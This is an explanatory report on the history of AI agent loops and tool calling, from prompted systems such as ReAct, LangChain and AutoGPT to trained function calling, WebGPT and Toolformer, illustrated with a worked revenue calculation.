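# From scripted agent loops to tool calling trained into reasoning models

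## The loop that lets a language model use tools, and the decisions in it

A language model is a program that reads text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It can write "I have sent the email", but another program has to send the email. Tool use connects the model to such programs. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a search engine, a calculator or a command line. To use one, the model produces a tool call, which is text or a structured record that names the tool and gives its arguments (the inputs it needs). A surrounding program reads the tool call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text.

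Engineers call the surrounding program the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. The agent loop is the repeated cycle of model output, tool execution and tool result, and an "AI agent" is usually a model running in such a loop. In 2022 and 2023 developers built these loops out of prompts and scripts, mostly around models with no special training for the job. By 2026 the large AI companies were using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, to produce models that call tools in the middle of their reasoning. The loop has changed rather little, apart from who or what makes the choices inside it.

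### One question, three runs of the model

Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, gives a small example. A user asks for the total revenue from 150 units sold at $50 each, and how that compares with average monthly revenue. The model has two tools, a calculator and a way to query a sales database.

Before the model runs, the harness builds the context, which is all the text the model can read when it produces its next output. The context holds the user's question, any standing instructions from the developer, and a definition of each tool, which gives its name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the arguments it accepts. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, its servers insert these definitions in a syntax the model has been trained on, and the definitions take up room in the context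 like any other text. The context does not include the tool's code. Claude receives only the definition and, later, the result, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*.

The model then generates text that names the calculator and gives it the expression `150 * 50`. Developers normally see a tool call as a structured record, but the model writes it token by token, like the rest of its output. The raw form is visible in gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. In the format that OpenAI documents for them, the model writes a header that names the function as the message's recipient, then the arguments, and then a special marker for a call. When the model produces that marker, the program running it stops generation and passes the text on for execution.

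The harness runs the calculator, gets 7500 and appends the number to the context. The model then runs a second time, on the question, the tool definitions, the first call and its result. It writes a database query for the average of the revenue figures. The harness runs the query and appends the answer, 5200. On its third run, the model writes a reply to the user that revenue is $7,500, which is 44% above the monthly average of $5,200. This output contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

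Coding agents that work for hours follow the same rule. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's software agent, repeats the cycle until the model stops emitting tool calls and produces a message for the user. He also notes that the input grows with every call, because the model keeps nothing between runs and Codex has to resend the whole conversation each time. A single request to Codex can involve hundreds of calls, so a long task can exhaust the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens for one run.

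The harness can also run on the model provider's servers. Anthropic runs the loop this way for web search and a few other tools, so the model may search several times before the caller (the developer or program that sends it requests through its software interface, or API) receives anything back. The loop has an iteration limit. When the model reaches it, the server returns an unfinished response, and the caller must send the conversation again for the work to continue.

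### Nine control decisions

Even the revenue question leaves many choices open. The table lists nine choices that have to be made in an agent loop, called control decisions from here on. This report says that a model "chooses" when the text it generates determines the decision, without implying anything about what happens inside the model.

| Control decision | Example from the revenue question |
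|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool | Write the product of 150 and 50 directly, or send it to the calculator |
| Which tool | Use the database, and not the calculator, for the monthly average |
| The arguments | The exact wording of the database query |
| How much to think between calls | Write out a check of the 7500 before going on, or go straight on |
| The order of steps | Calculate first and query second, or the reverse |
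| When to stop | Answer after two calls, or make a third to look at last year's sales |
| What stays in context | Keep a long database result in full, or keep a one-line summary |
| Whether to delegate | Give the database work to a second model with its own context |
| Whether a call is executed | Run the query at once, or wait for a person to approve it |

A developer can write most of these choices into code, request them in the prompt, or leave them to the model. OpenAI gives callers a setting for the first two decisions. By default, the model decides whether to call tools and how many calls to make. Callers can instead require it to call at least one tool, require one named tool, limit it to a subset, or forbid tools altogether. The code can supply some arguments and the model the rest. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in anything their code already knows. For example,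 if the customer has picked an order from a menu, the refund function should take the order number from the program.

The caller has less direct control over thinking. The main control in Claude's API is an "effort" level, which Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes as "soft guidance". The caller can use it to make thinking more or less likely, but the model still decides on each request whether to think.

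Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows from agents by whether code or the model decides the order of steps. In a workflow, code fixes the path beforehand. For example, a program might have the model draft an outline, check the outline against some criteria, and only then ask for the full document. In an agent, the model directs its own process and tool use. Either the code or a central model can also split a task into pieces for other models to work on. Usually, the model ends the loop by giving an answer, and the harness stops it after a set number of iterations if the model hasn't finished.

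Some decisions have moved from the user to the harness rather than to the model. Bolin recounts that in an early version of Codex, the user had to type a command to summarize a conversation that had grown too long. Codex now does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold set in the harness.

Execution differs from the other eight decisions because a model's output is text, however capable the model is. Anthropic writes that "The model never runs anything on its own". A model may learn to ask permission before a risky command, but a program still has to run the command and can block it.

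### What it means for control to move into the model

People who write about agents often describe tool use as having moved inside the model. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of research on agents, give the idea a formal statement. They write π for a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions in a given situation, and θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In what they call a pipeline-based agent, the action *a* comes out of handwritten logic applied to the model's policy:

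`a = f_pipeline(π_θ)`

In a "model-native" agent the handwritten function drops out, and the policy of the agent simply is the policy of the model:

`π_agent ≡ π_θ`

Read literally, the second formula fits hardly any product on sale, because a caller who forbids a tool or caps the number of iterations still acts on the model's policy from outside. The formula works better as the end point of a scale. It also doesn't specify what happens when control "moves", which could mean at least three different things.

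In the weakest sense, the model makes the choice when its generated text determines what happens next, as a script or a person did before. This requires no training in tool use. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* documents an old format in which the developer described the tools in the prompt, along with a pattern for calling them. Asked for the share price of General Motors, Claude wrote a call to look up the ticker symbol, received it, and then wrote a second call to get the price. The developer's code only had to detect the end of each call, run it and paste in the result. Claude chose the tools, their order and their arguments, though Anthropic warned that the format was not optimized for Claude 3, its current models at the time, and recommended offering no more than three to five tools. ReAct, a prompting method from 2022, also let the model choose the next action.

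A stronger claim is that training has made the model good at the choice. For common operations such as running shell commands and editing files, Anthropic now publishes tool definitions that it calls "trained-in". The old guide had told developers that Claude had no built-in tools and that no set of definitions worked best. Anthropic says it optimized Claude on thousands of successful attempts with these exact definitions, and that Claude therefore calls these tools more reliably and recovers from errors better than with custom tools that do the same things. The company gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible. Anthropic also cautions, in its cookbook of code examples, that Claude can call tools too readily when left free to choose, and suggests a detailed prompt explaining when not to call them.

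Control can also move to the model because the caller can no longer override its choice. The clearest case is the loss of forced tool use, an API setting that makes a model call either some tool or a named one. Anthropic's *Define tools* lists six models that reject the setting with an error, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 still accept it. Even with those six, the caller keeps part of the choice, because it can forbid tools and use the prompt to influence which tool the model picks.

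In practice, one of these three senses can hold without the others. Claude chose tools in the legacy format, which its makers had not tuned it for. Claude Opus 5 comes after years of further training, but a caller can still overrule it. Even a single call can be divided, since a caller who forces tool use picks the tool while the model still writes the arguments. Saying that a model "decides when to search" therefore leaves open whether it searches at sensible moments and whether anyone can make it search.

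### Prompting, imitation and trial and error

Prompting changes the text the model reads but not its parameters. For the revenue question, a developer could put a worked example in the context, with a similar question, a calculator call, a database query and an answer. The example makes the model more likely to follow the same pattern. This takes little effort and works at once, but the effect lasts only while the example is in the context. Sang and colleagues argue that behaviour obtained this way is brittle. They say the model has learned only that such steps look plausible in that context, not why they work, so it is liable to fail on questions unlike the examples. They rely on the premise that ordinary training text rarely contains complete written-out procedures.

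Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. Developers collect transcripts of tasks done properly, including the tool calls, and adjust the model so that it gives a higher probability to each next token in them. After training on enough transcripts, the model will write a database query for a question about averages without an example in the prompt. Because the model learns by imitation, somebody has to supply the transcripts. Sang and colleagues consider this the main obstacle for agents, because complete transcripts of long tasks, such as researching and writing a report, are prohibitively expensive for people to produce, and a model can only generate synthetic ones as good as its abilities allow. Imitation also ties the model to the path in the transcript, even where another would have worked as well.

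In reinforcement learning there is no transcript to copy. The model attempts a task many times, and each complete attempt, with its tool calls and their results, is a rollout. A scoring procedure gives every rollout a number, the reward, and training raises the probability of the kind of attempt that scored well. Sang and colleagues write the aim as

`θ* = argmax_θ E[R(τ)], with τ drawn from π_θ`

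where τ is a rollout, R(τ) its reward, and E the average over the rollouts that the model produces with parameters θ. Training searches for the parameters θ* that make this average as high as possible. Suppose the reward for the revenue question is 1 if the final answer contains both $7,500 and 44%, and 0 otherwise. A rollout in which the model invents a monthly average will almost always score 0, and one in which it queries the database can score 1. Over many such questions querying becomes more probable, although nobody has written a rule or an example that calls for it.

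A score of this kind is an outcome reward, because it depends only on the final result. It lets developers train a model without the transcripts, but it can also reinforce useless steps. A rollout with five pointless calculator calls and a correct answer still scores 1, so training can reinforce those calls along with the useful ones. Many tasks also have no answer that a program can check. Sang and colleagues give the example of a research report, whose worth lies partly in insight and critical judgement. They add that on the open web, where much of the material is unreliable, outcome rewards may amplify a model's fabrications by rewarding spurious correlations. Developers also combine the methods. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained its K2 model on large numbers of synthetic tool-use transcripts as well as by reinforcement learning. Even a model trained in both ways receives a prompt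 before it makes its first call.

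## 2022–2023: loops run by prompts and scripts

In May 2022 the Israeli company AI21 Labs published MRKL (Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language, pronounced "miracle"), a design for connecting a language model to calculators, databases and other programs. Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022), in *MRKL Systems*, argued that a language model can't know things like today's exchange rate or a company's client list, and that it is poor at exact calculation. They cited results in which OpenAI's GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right but only 9% of five-digit ones.

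A MRKL system has a router and a set of modules called experts. An expert can be a language model or an ordinary program such as a currency converter. The router, a neural network, sends each request to the expert that suits it best. The expert's output goes back to the user or on to another expert. If no expert fits, the general language model answers. To add a tool, AI21 would only have to retrain the router, which takes far less work than retraining the large model.

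The router also has to produce the tool's arguments, for example by turning "I lost one ball" into a subtraction for a calculator. AI21's language model could often do this after seeing a few examples in its prompt, but not reliably enough for a product. Karpas and colleagues therefore trained it on arithmetic problems generated from templates. They used prompt-tuning, which trains a few extra input values and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. After training only on single-digit problems, the system got every addition right with numbers of up to nine digits, and at least 98% of multiplications. The calculator did the arithmetic, so every error came from sending it the wrong numbers or operation. The skill did not carry over to every kind of problem, though. The system got only 16% right when it was trained on numerals and tested on numbers spelled out as words, and 48% right when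 it was trained on addition and tested on division.

AI21 had trained a model to make two of the nine control decisions, which tool to call and what arguments to pass. The method that spread over the following year used no such training.

### ReAct

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined two existing ways of prompting. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, but it can use only its memorized knowledge. In other experiments, models had chosen actions in games or on web pages, mostly without writing down any reasoning. ReAct, short for "reasoning" and "acting", has the model write both its reasoning and its actions in one text. Yao and colleagues, who worked at Princeton and Google, mainly used PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, and did not change any of those parameters.

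They describe the idea as a larger set of possible actions. Let *A* be the actions that a task allows, such as searching Wikipedia, and *L* the set of all possible pieces of text. A ReAct agent chooses from both:

`Â = A ∪ L`

An action from *A* goes to the outside world and brings back an observation. A piece of text from *L*, which they call a thought, brings back nothing. Its only effect is on the context *c*, to which the harness appends it:

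`c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t)`

A thought therefore has an effect only because the model reads it when writing what comes next. In a thought, the model can split a question into parts, pick the useful sentence out of a search result, or note that a search failed and another name might work better.

For questions about facts, the model had three actions. `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name, or five similar names if there was no such page. `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence on the page that contained the string, like the find function in a browser. `finish[answer]` ended the task. Yao and colleagues deliberately chose a weaker search tool than others that existed, to imitate a person using Wikipedia and to force the model to reason about what to look up.

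The model learned the format from worked examples in its prompt, six for one set of questions and three for another. The researchers wrote these by hand, typing out their thoughts next to the actions they took, and found that more examples didn't help. Here is how the revenue question might look in this format, with a calculator and a sales database in place of Wikipedia:

```
Question: We sold 150 units at $50 each. What is the total revenue,
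and how does it compare with average monthly revenue?
Thought 1: I need to multiply 150 by 50, then find the average
monthly revenue in the sales database.
Action 1: Calculate[150 * 50]
Observation 1: 7500
Thought 2: Total revenue is $7,500. Next I need the monthly average.
Action 2: Query[SELECT AVG(revenue) FROM monthly_sales]
Observation 2: 5200
Thought 3: 7500 / 5200 is about 1.44, so revenue is 44% above average.
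Action 3: Finish[$7,500, which is 44% above the average of $5,200]
```

The model writes the thoughts and actions, and the harness writes the observations. Nothing in the model enforces this division. An observation follows almost every action in the examples, so the most probable continuation after `Action 2` is a line that begins `Observation 2:` and gives a figure. If generation were not stopped, the model would invent a monthly average and continue as if the database had returned it.

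In *ReAct Prompting*, Yao (2023) published code that runs the method on GPT-3 and prevents this with a stop sequence, a string that makes the model's provider stop generating text. At step 2 the string is a line break followed by `Observation 2:`. When generation stops, the harness extracts the action, runs it, writes the observation line itself and calls the model again on the longer text. The loop allows seven steps for HotpotQA, one of the question sets. If the model has not finished by then, the code submits an empty answer.

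The harness also needs a parser, a piece of code that finds the action in the model's text. Parsers of this period worked by matching exact strings, so a small departure from the format could break them. LangChain, an open-source library that packaged such loops for other developers, had a parser for the bracketed format. It rejects this line:

```
Action: query the sales database for average monthly revenue
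```

LangChain's parser looks for a tool name followed by square brackets and raises an error if it finds none, even when a person would understand the output. If the arguments themselves contain brackets, the pattern stops at the first closing one. A database query with a bracketed column name would therefore be cut short and sent to the database without raising a parser error. Yao's code partly handles a missing action line. It keeps the first line of the output as the thought and calls the model again with a prompt that already ends in `Action 2:`, so the model only has to write the action.

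### What ReAct achieved

Yao and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks. HotpotQA has questions that require two or more Wikipedia passages, and FEVER has claims that the model must use Wikipedia to label as supported, refuted or undecidable. ALFWorld is a text game in which the player does household tasks, such as finding a spray bottle and putting it on the toilet. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the model must buy one that fits a description.

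To isolate the effect of combining thoughts with actions, the ReAct paper made its comparison prompts by deleting parts of the ReAct examples. The reasoning-only prompt left out the actions and observations, and the acting-only prompt left out the thoughts. The paper also ran the reasoning-only prompt 21 times per question and took the most common answer. All figures in the table are percentages of tasks solved.

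| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 | | |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 | | |
| Reasoning only, most common of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 | | |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Best combination of ReAct and reasoning only | 35.1 | 64.6 | | |
| Systems trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

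ReAct did better than acting alone on all four benchmarks. On HotpotQA, however, it was less accurate than reasoning alone and, despite its access to Wikipedia, slightly less accurate than a prompt that asked directly for the answer. On FEVER it beat a single chain of thought by more than four points, but taking the most common answer from 21 chains came within half a point of it. Systems trained on these two benchmarks scored far higher. They used about 140,000 examples for HotpotQA and 90,000 for FEVER, according to *ReAct*, a summary by Yao and Cao (2022) on Google's research blog.

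The games gave much better results. On ALFWorld, ReAct had two examples in its prompt and beat a system trained to imitate 100,000 expert runs for each type of task. The 71% is the result for the best of six prompt variants, but the average of 57% was still well above the 45% of the best acting-only variant. On WebShop, human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time, about 20 points more than ReAct.

To find out why ReAct scored lower than reasoning alone on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues read 200 transcripts, with 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each method. In this sample, invented facts or steps caused 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. Even among correct answers, 14% of those from reasoning alone rested on something invented, compared with 6% of ReAct's. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures and only 16% of the failures of reasoning alone. The researchers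 attribute this to ReAct's fixed alternation of thought, action and observation, which gives the model less freedom in how it reasons. Another 29% of ReAct's failures were correct answers whose wording didn't match the official one.

The best scores on the two question sets came from switching between methods. In one version, the system tried ReAct first and fell back on the most common chain-of-thought answer if ReAct ran out of steps. In the other, it started with the chains of thought and turned to ReAct if fewer than half of them gave the same answer. A rule based on the number of steps or votes triggered the switch, although Yao and colleagues write that they "let the model decide" when to switch.

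The method also worked on GPT-3, though how it compared with PaLM varied by task. Yao reports that GPT-3 succeeded in 78.4% of ALFWorld games, compared with 70.9% for PaLM, but scored lower than PaLM on WebShop (35.8% against 40%) and on a sample of FEVER claims (54% against 62.2%).

### LangChain's agent executor

ReAct's prompts contained hand-written examples for each task, which is inconvenient for developers who often add tools. LangChain replaced the examples with instructions. The source code labels its standard agent an "Attempt to implement MRKL systems", but LangChain uses a general language model with a ReAct-style prompt to do the routing, rather than a trained router.

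The prompt is a template with gaps for the tools and the question. It opens with "Answer the following questions as best you can", then lists the tools with their descriptions and gives the format, which LangChain's *FORMAT_INSTRUCTIONS* preserves. The model must write a `Thought`, an `Action` naming one of the tools, and an `Action Input` with the arguments on a separate line. An `Observation` follows, and the cycle can repeat any number of times until the model writes `Final Answer`. The template ends with the word `Thought:`, so the model's first output has to be a thought.

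A component called the agent executor runs the loop. LangChain's code goes through these steps:

1. It joins all earlier thoughts, actions and observations into one text, the scratchpad, and inserts it at the end of the prompt.
2. It calls the model, with the word `Observation:` at the start of a line as the stop sequence.
3. It passes the output to the parser, which returns either a tool name with its input or a final answer.
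4. For a final answer, it ends the loop. Otherwise it looks up the tool by name, runs it and records the result. If the model has named a tool that doesn't exist, the executor returns a message to that effect as the observation.

By default, the executor ended a run after 15 iterations. A developer could change the number, add a time limit or remove the cap, though according to a comment in the code, removing it could lead to an infinite loop. When a run reached the limit, the default method, `force`, returned a fixed sentence stating that the agent had stopped. The alternative, `generate`, added a line to the scratchpad stating that a final answer was now due, then called the model one last time.

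A demonstration in LangChain's *Max Iterations* uses a prompt written to trap the model. According to the prompt, the only available tool is called Jester, it works only on the third call, and anyone who denies this is lying. The model calls Jester, gets the reply that it is not a valid tool, writes "I should try Jester again" and gets the same reply. The run then stops at its limit of two iterations. Because `generate` is switched on, LangChain calls the model once more for a final answer. The model returns "Jester is the tool to use for this question," which does not answer the question.

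A separate setting controlled how the executor handled malformed output. In the version of the code described here, a parsing error stopped the whole program by default. If the developer turned on error handling, the executor replaced the observation with an error message and let the model try again. These messages were not very informative until *Improving Resilience of MRKL Agent*, a change Deepak S V contributed to the library, made them specific, so that the model would read "Invalid Format: Missing 'Action:' after 'Thought:'". Deepak S V described gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, as especially likely to break the format. Each retry used up an iteration and required another paid call to the model.

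### AutoGPT, BabyAGI and HuggingGPT

ReAct and LangChain's executor answered one question at a time. In the spring of 2023, several projects ran the loop on open-ended goals instead. The programmer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*. It connected OpenAI's GPT models to commands for tasks such as searching the web and writing files. The user gave the agent a name, a role and some goals, and the model proposed one command after another.

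AutoGPT's prompt required every reply to be in JSON, a standard format for structured data with named fields. If someone had attached a sales database, a reply on the revenue question might have looked like this, with some fields left out:

```
{
  "thoughts": {
    "text": "I have the total and need the monthly average.",
    "plan": "- query the sales database\n- compare the two figures",
    "criticism": "I should not guess the average."
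  },
  "command": {
    "name": "query_sales",
    "args": {"measure": "average monthly revenue"}
  }
}
```

Only the `command` had a direct effect. As sudoapps explains in *technical dive into autogpt*, the harness parsed the command from the reply, matched it to a function and ran that function with the arguments. The plan and the criticism were thoughts in ReAct's sense, since they had an effect only if the model read them later. The criticism field made the model write some criticism at every step, even when there was nothing to criticize. The format was still only a request in a prompt, and a reply with a missing quotation mark was as unusable as a ReAct action without brackets.

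AutoGPT had a memory store outside the model for material that no longer fitted in the context window. By default, the store was a file on the user's computer, but users could switch to Redis (a database program) or Pinecone (a hosted service that retrieves stored text by similarity of meaning). The harness stored and retrieved the material, so the model could use an old result only if the harness put it back into the context.

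AutoGPT also asked the user before running the model's commands. According to *Auto GPT*, the project's user instructions, after each action the user could type `y` to authorize one command, `y -N` to authorize the next N, or `n` to quit, or could write feedback for the model. In continuous mode the program didn't ask and ran, in the project's words, "without user authorisation, 100% automated". The model could then end the run itself with a command declaring the task complete.

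Smaller loops often had no such check. In *python react pattern*, the programmer Simon Willison's short version of ReAct, the harness passes the model's calculator expressions to a Python function that evaluates any code it receives. Willison calls this "dangerous" in his notes and recommends running the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the harm it can do.

BabyAGI, another popular experiment, divided the work among three prompts. The user supplied an objective and a first task. The model used one prompt to carry out a task, another to create new tasks, and a third to put the list in order of priority. Sudoapps describes these as three agents, each with its own prompt, constraints and context, though "agent" here means little more than a separate call to a model. The model decided which tasks to add and how to order them, but the script fixed the cycle, so the model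 couldn't skip the reordering or carry out three tasks before creating new ones.

HuggingGPT, also from 2023, gave the model even less control over the sequence. It used ChatGPT to direct other AI models in four fixed stages: plan the tasks, select a model for each, run the models, and write the reply. For a request to describe a photo aloud, the plan might contain an image-captioning task and a speech task. ChatGPT made the plan before the other models ran, so it couldn't use the caption in planning. A ReAct agent could change course after every observation, but this required another call to the model each time.

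### Failures of the script and failures of the model

Agents built this way often got stuck. Yao and colleagues found one frequent error specific to ReAct, in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. They classify this as a reasoning error but suspect that greedy decoding, in which the harness always takes the most probable next token, played a part. Once a transcript contains the same action twice, a third repetition becomes more probable, and greedy decoding never picks a less likely alternative. They didn't test this suspicion by trying other decoding methods. Yao's code also doesn't check for repeated actions, although a few lines could have caught them. A better-trained model might have tried something else after the first failure, so the problem lay in both the script and the model.

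Failed searches account for another 23% of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA. The deliberately weak search tool returned either nothing or nothing useful from Wikipedia, and the model had trouble recovering and reformulating its query. It had only six examples to learn this from.

Models also lost track of their goals. In ALFWorld, the acting-only agent failed to split a goal into steps, or forgot what it had already done. Adding thoughts helped, but how much depended on their content. Yao and colleagues rewrote the examples so that the thoughts stated only the current goal and the current step toward it, without saying when a step was finished, what came next, or where an object was likely to be. The best score fell from 71% to 53%. A model not trained for the task could keep track of a goal over dozens of moves, but to do it well it needed prompt examples in which a person had written out this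 fuller reasoning.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes even that much. It concludes that neither the alternation of thoughts and actions nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's results on tasks such as ALFWorld. It attributes the results to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task. Trivial changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, disrupted performance. Yao's code gives some support to this explanation. ALFWorld has six types of task, and for every game the script reads the type from the game's file name and inserts two solved games of the same type into the prompt, so the model never had to identify the type itself. But similarity can't easily explain the gap between ReAct and acting alone in the original experiment, because both prompts used the same solved games. It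 seems more likely to explain why both did so well compared with systems trained on thousands of games.

The clearest evidence that the model itself was a bottleneck comes from a smaller experiment in *ReAct*. Yao and colleagues tested four methods on HotpotQA with the 8-billion- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM: answering directly, reasoning only, acting only and ReAct. With prompting alone, ReAct was the worst of the four, because the small models struggled to learn both reasoning and acting from a handful of examples. It became the best after the researchers fine-tuned the small models on 3,000 successful transcripts from PaLM-540B. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B.

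The loop, the format and the Wikipedia tool were the same before and after, so the improvement must have come from the training. Fine-tuning on direct answers or on reasoning alone helped much less. The researchers argue that a model trained on those transcripts mostly learns to memorize facts, some of them wrong, while one trained on transcripts with searches learns how to find information. The experiment covers only one benchmark and three tools, and it doesn't show that the skill would carry over to other benchmarks or tools. Still, fine-tuning on 3,000 examples made up for a large difference in model size. Toolformer and function calling took the training of tool calls much further in 2023.

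The cost of these systems came mostly from the design of the loop, in which the harness resends the whole transcript at every step. With a prompt of *p* tokens and *s* new tokens per step, a run of *n* steps makes the model read

`n·p + s·n(n − 1)/2`

tokens in total. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 200 more per step, 15 steps come to 36,000 tokens of input, for a transcript that is only 4,000 tokens long at the end. A model that repeats itself makes this worse, and so does a parser that forces retries. On their project page, Auto-GPT's developers wrote that a full day of development could easily cost $20 in API fees. They were asking for sponsors at the time, and the figure says nothing about the cost of a finished task.

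### Who made each decision

The model already made more of the choices than the phrase "scripted agent" suggests. The table gives the usual arrangement in the systems above.

| Control decision | Who made it in 2022–2023 |
|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool | The model, within a format that called for an action or a final answer after each thought |
| Which tool | The model, from the developer's list; in MRKL, a trained router |
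| The arguments | The model, as free text that a parser had to accept |
| How much to think between calls | Mostly the format, with one thought per action; in ALFWorld and WebShop, the model |
| The order of steps | The model in ReAct, LangChain and AutoGPT; the script for the cycle in BabyAGI and the stages in HuggingGPT |
| When to stop | The model, under a limit on steps or time set in the harness |
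| What stays in context | The harness, which kept everything or retrieved text from a memory store |
| Whether to delegate | The script, where a system divided the work among several prompts or models |
| Whether a call is executed | The harness, which usually ran any call it could parse; in AutoGPT, the user, unless continuous mode was on |

Except for MRKL's router and the fine-tuned PaLM models, the models had not been trained for these loops. They made their choices by continuing a text whose pattern someone else had written. Developers controlled the prompt, the parser and the loop, so they could easily overrule the model. A person could even edit its reasoning partway through a task. In one ALFWorld game, ReAct failed because a thought at step 17 contained a false statement. Yao and colleagues deleted that sentence, added hints to a thought at step 23, and let the model continue from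 the edited text. It then completed the task.

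## 2023–2024: models trained to choose a function and fill in its arguments

OpenAI had trained a language model to use a web browser ten months before ReAct appeared. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) started from GPT-3, which could not operate their browser because it didn't know the format of the commands. They changed the model's parameters to fix this, whereas ReAct later got around this kind of problem with examples in the prompt.

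### WebGPT

WebGPT's browser worked entirely in text. At each step the model read the question, part of the current web page and a short summary of its session so far, and wrote one command. It could search with Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage or stop browsing. The harness started a fresh context at every step, so the model had no record of earlier pages beyond the summary. The harness also ended the session if the model reached a limit on actions (100 in the main tests) or on the total length of its quotations. After browsing ended, the model wrote an answer based on the passages it had quoted.

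The training used two kinds of human data. People answered about 6,000 questions with the same browser, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate their commands. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers written by the models. With most of these comparisons, the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score *r*. The difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

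`P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))`

Nakano and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the browsing model to produce answers with higher scores. Separately, they ran the imitation-trained model 64 times on each question and kept the answer with the highest score. Compared with single answers from the imitation-trained model, people preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers 58% of the time and the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time. Combining the two methods added little, so the final system used no reinforcement learning. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, but each answer took 64 browsing sessions.

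### Toolformer

WebGPT needed thousands of human demonstrations for a single browser. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, wanted a model to learn several tools from a handful of examples each. They used GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. GPT-J produced most of its own training data in four steps:

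1. A prompt with a few handwritten examples led GPT-J to insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text. A sentence about sales might become "Selling 150 units at $50 each brings in [Calculator(150 * 50)] $7,500."
2. A program ran every call and recorded the result.
3. A filter discarded calls whose results didn't help GPT-J predict the text that followed.
4. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on the texts with the remaining calls and results in place.

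The filter uses the model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. For a text *x* with a call at position *i*, the loss is

`L_i(z) = −Σ_{j≥i} w_{j−i} · log p(x_j | z, x_1 … x_{j−1})`

where *z* is extra text placed before the passage. The weights *w* shrink with distance and reach zero after five tokens, so a result has to help almost immediately. Schick and colleagues compare two losses. `L⁺` is the loss when *z* contains the call and its result. `L⁻` is the lower of the losses with no call at all and with the call but no result. They keep the call only if

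`L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ_f`

where τ_f is a margin they set for each tool. Including the bare call in `L⁻` matters because the wording of a question can hint at what comes next even without an answer.

In one text, a question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the figure, lowered the loss by 2.08. In another, which contained "85 patients (23%)", the model divided 85 by 23, which raised the loss slightly. The filter isn't perfect. A Wikipedia search prompted by a slogan about a "fast train to success" lowered the loss by 0.92, even though it returned a passage about a Canadian hit single.

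The trained model solved 40.4% of the problems in ASDiv, a set of maths word problems. With tool calls switched off, it solved 14.8%, and GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, solved 14.0%. On three sets of general-knowledge questions, the trained model beat GPT-J but trailed GPT-3. Schick and colleagues attributed this partly to their simple search engine and partly to the model's inability to rephrase a query after a bad result.

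The harness had a large part in deciding when Toolformer called a tool, although the paper describes the model as deciding for itself. Under greedy decoding, the model called a tool on only 8.5% of the questions in one set. The researchers therefore had the program start a call whenever the token that opens a call was among the ten most probable next tokens. This raised the share of questions with a tool call to 100% and accuracy from 19.3% to 26.3%. However, the model lost its useful tendency to call tools more often on questions it would otherwise have answered badly.

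Toolformer could make only one call per input, a limit that kept it from calling tools endlessly. It couldn't have handled the revenue question, which takes a calculator call and a database query. Even without the limit, it wouldn't have learned to chain calls, because GPT-J generated the training calls for each tool independently, so the data had no example in which the result of one call became the input of another.

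### Function calling

Developers usually want a model to call their own functions, which it has not seen in training. On 13 June 2023 OpenAI released versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for this purpose. According to *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), OpenAI had fine-tuned them to detect when a function was needed and to respond with arguments in the right format. The announcement does not describe the training data or give success rates.

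The developer describes each function in JSON Schema, a standard way of specifying which fields a JSON object has and what values they may take. For the sales database, the description might be:

```
{
  "name": "query_sales",
  "description": "Returns one revenue figure in dollars.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "measure": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["average_monthly_revenue", "total_revenue"]
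      }
    },
    "required": ["measure"]
  }
}
```

The `enum` field lists the allowed values. With this function and a similar one for the calculator, the revenue question takes three requests to the model:

1. The caller's program sends the user's question and both function descriptions. The model returns a call, `{"name": "calculate", "arguments": {"expression": "150 * 50"}}`.
2. The program runs its own calculator function and gets 7500. It sends a second request with the question, the descriptions, the call and the result. The model returns `{"name": "query_sales", "arguments": {"measure": "average_monthly_revenue"}}`.
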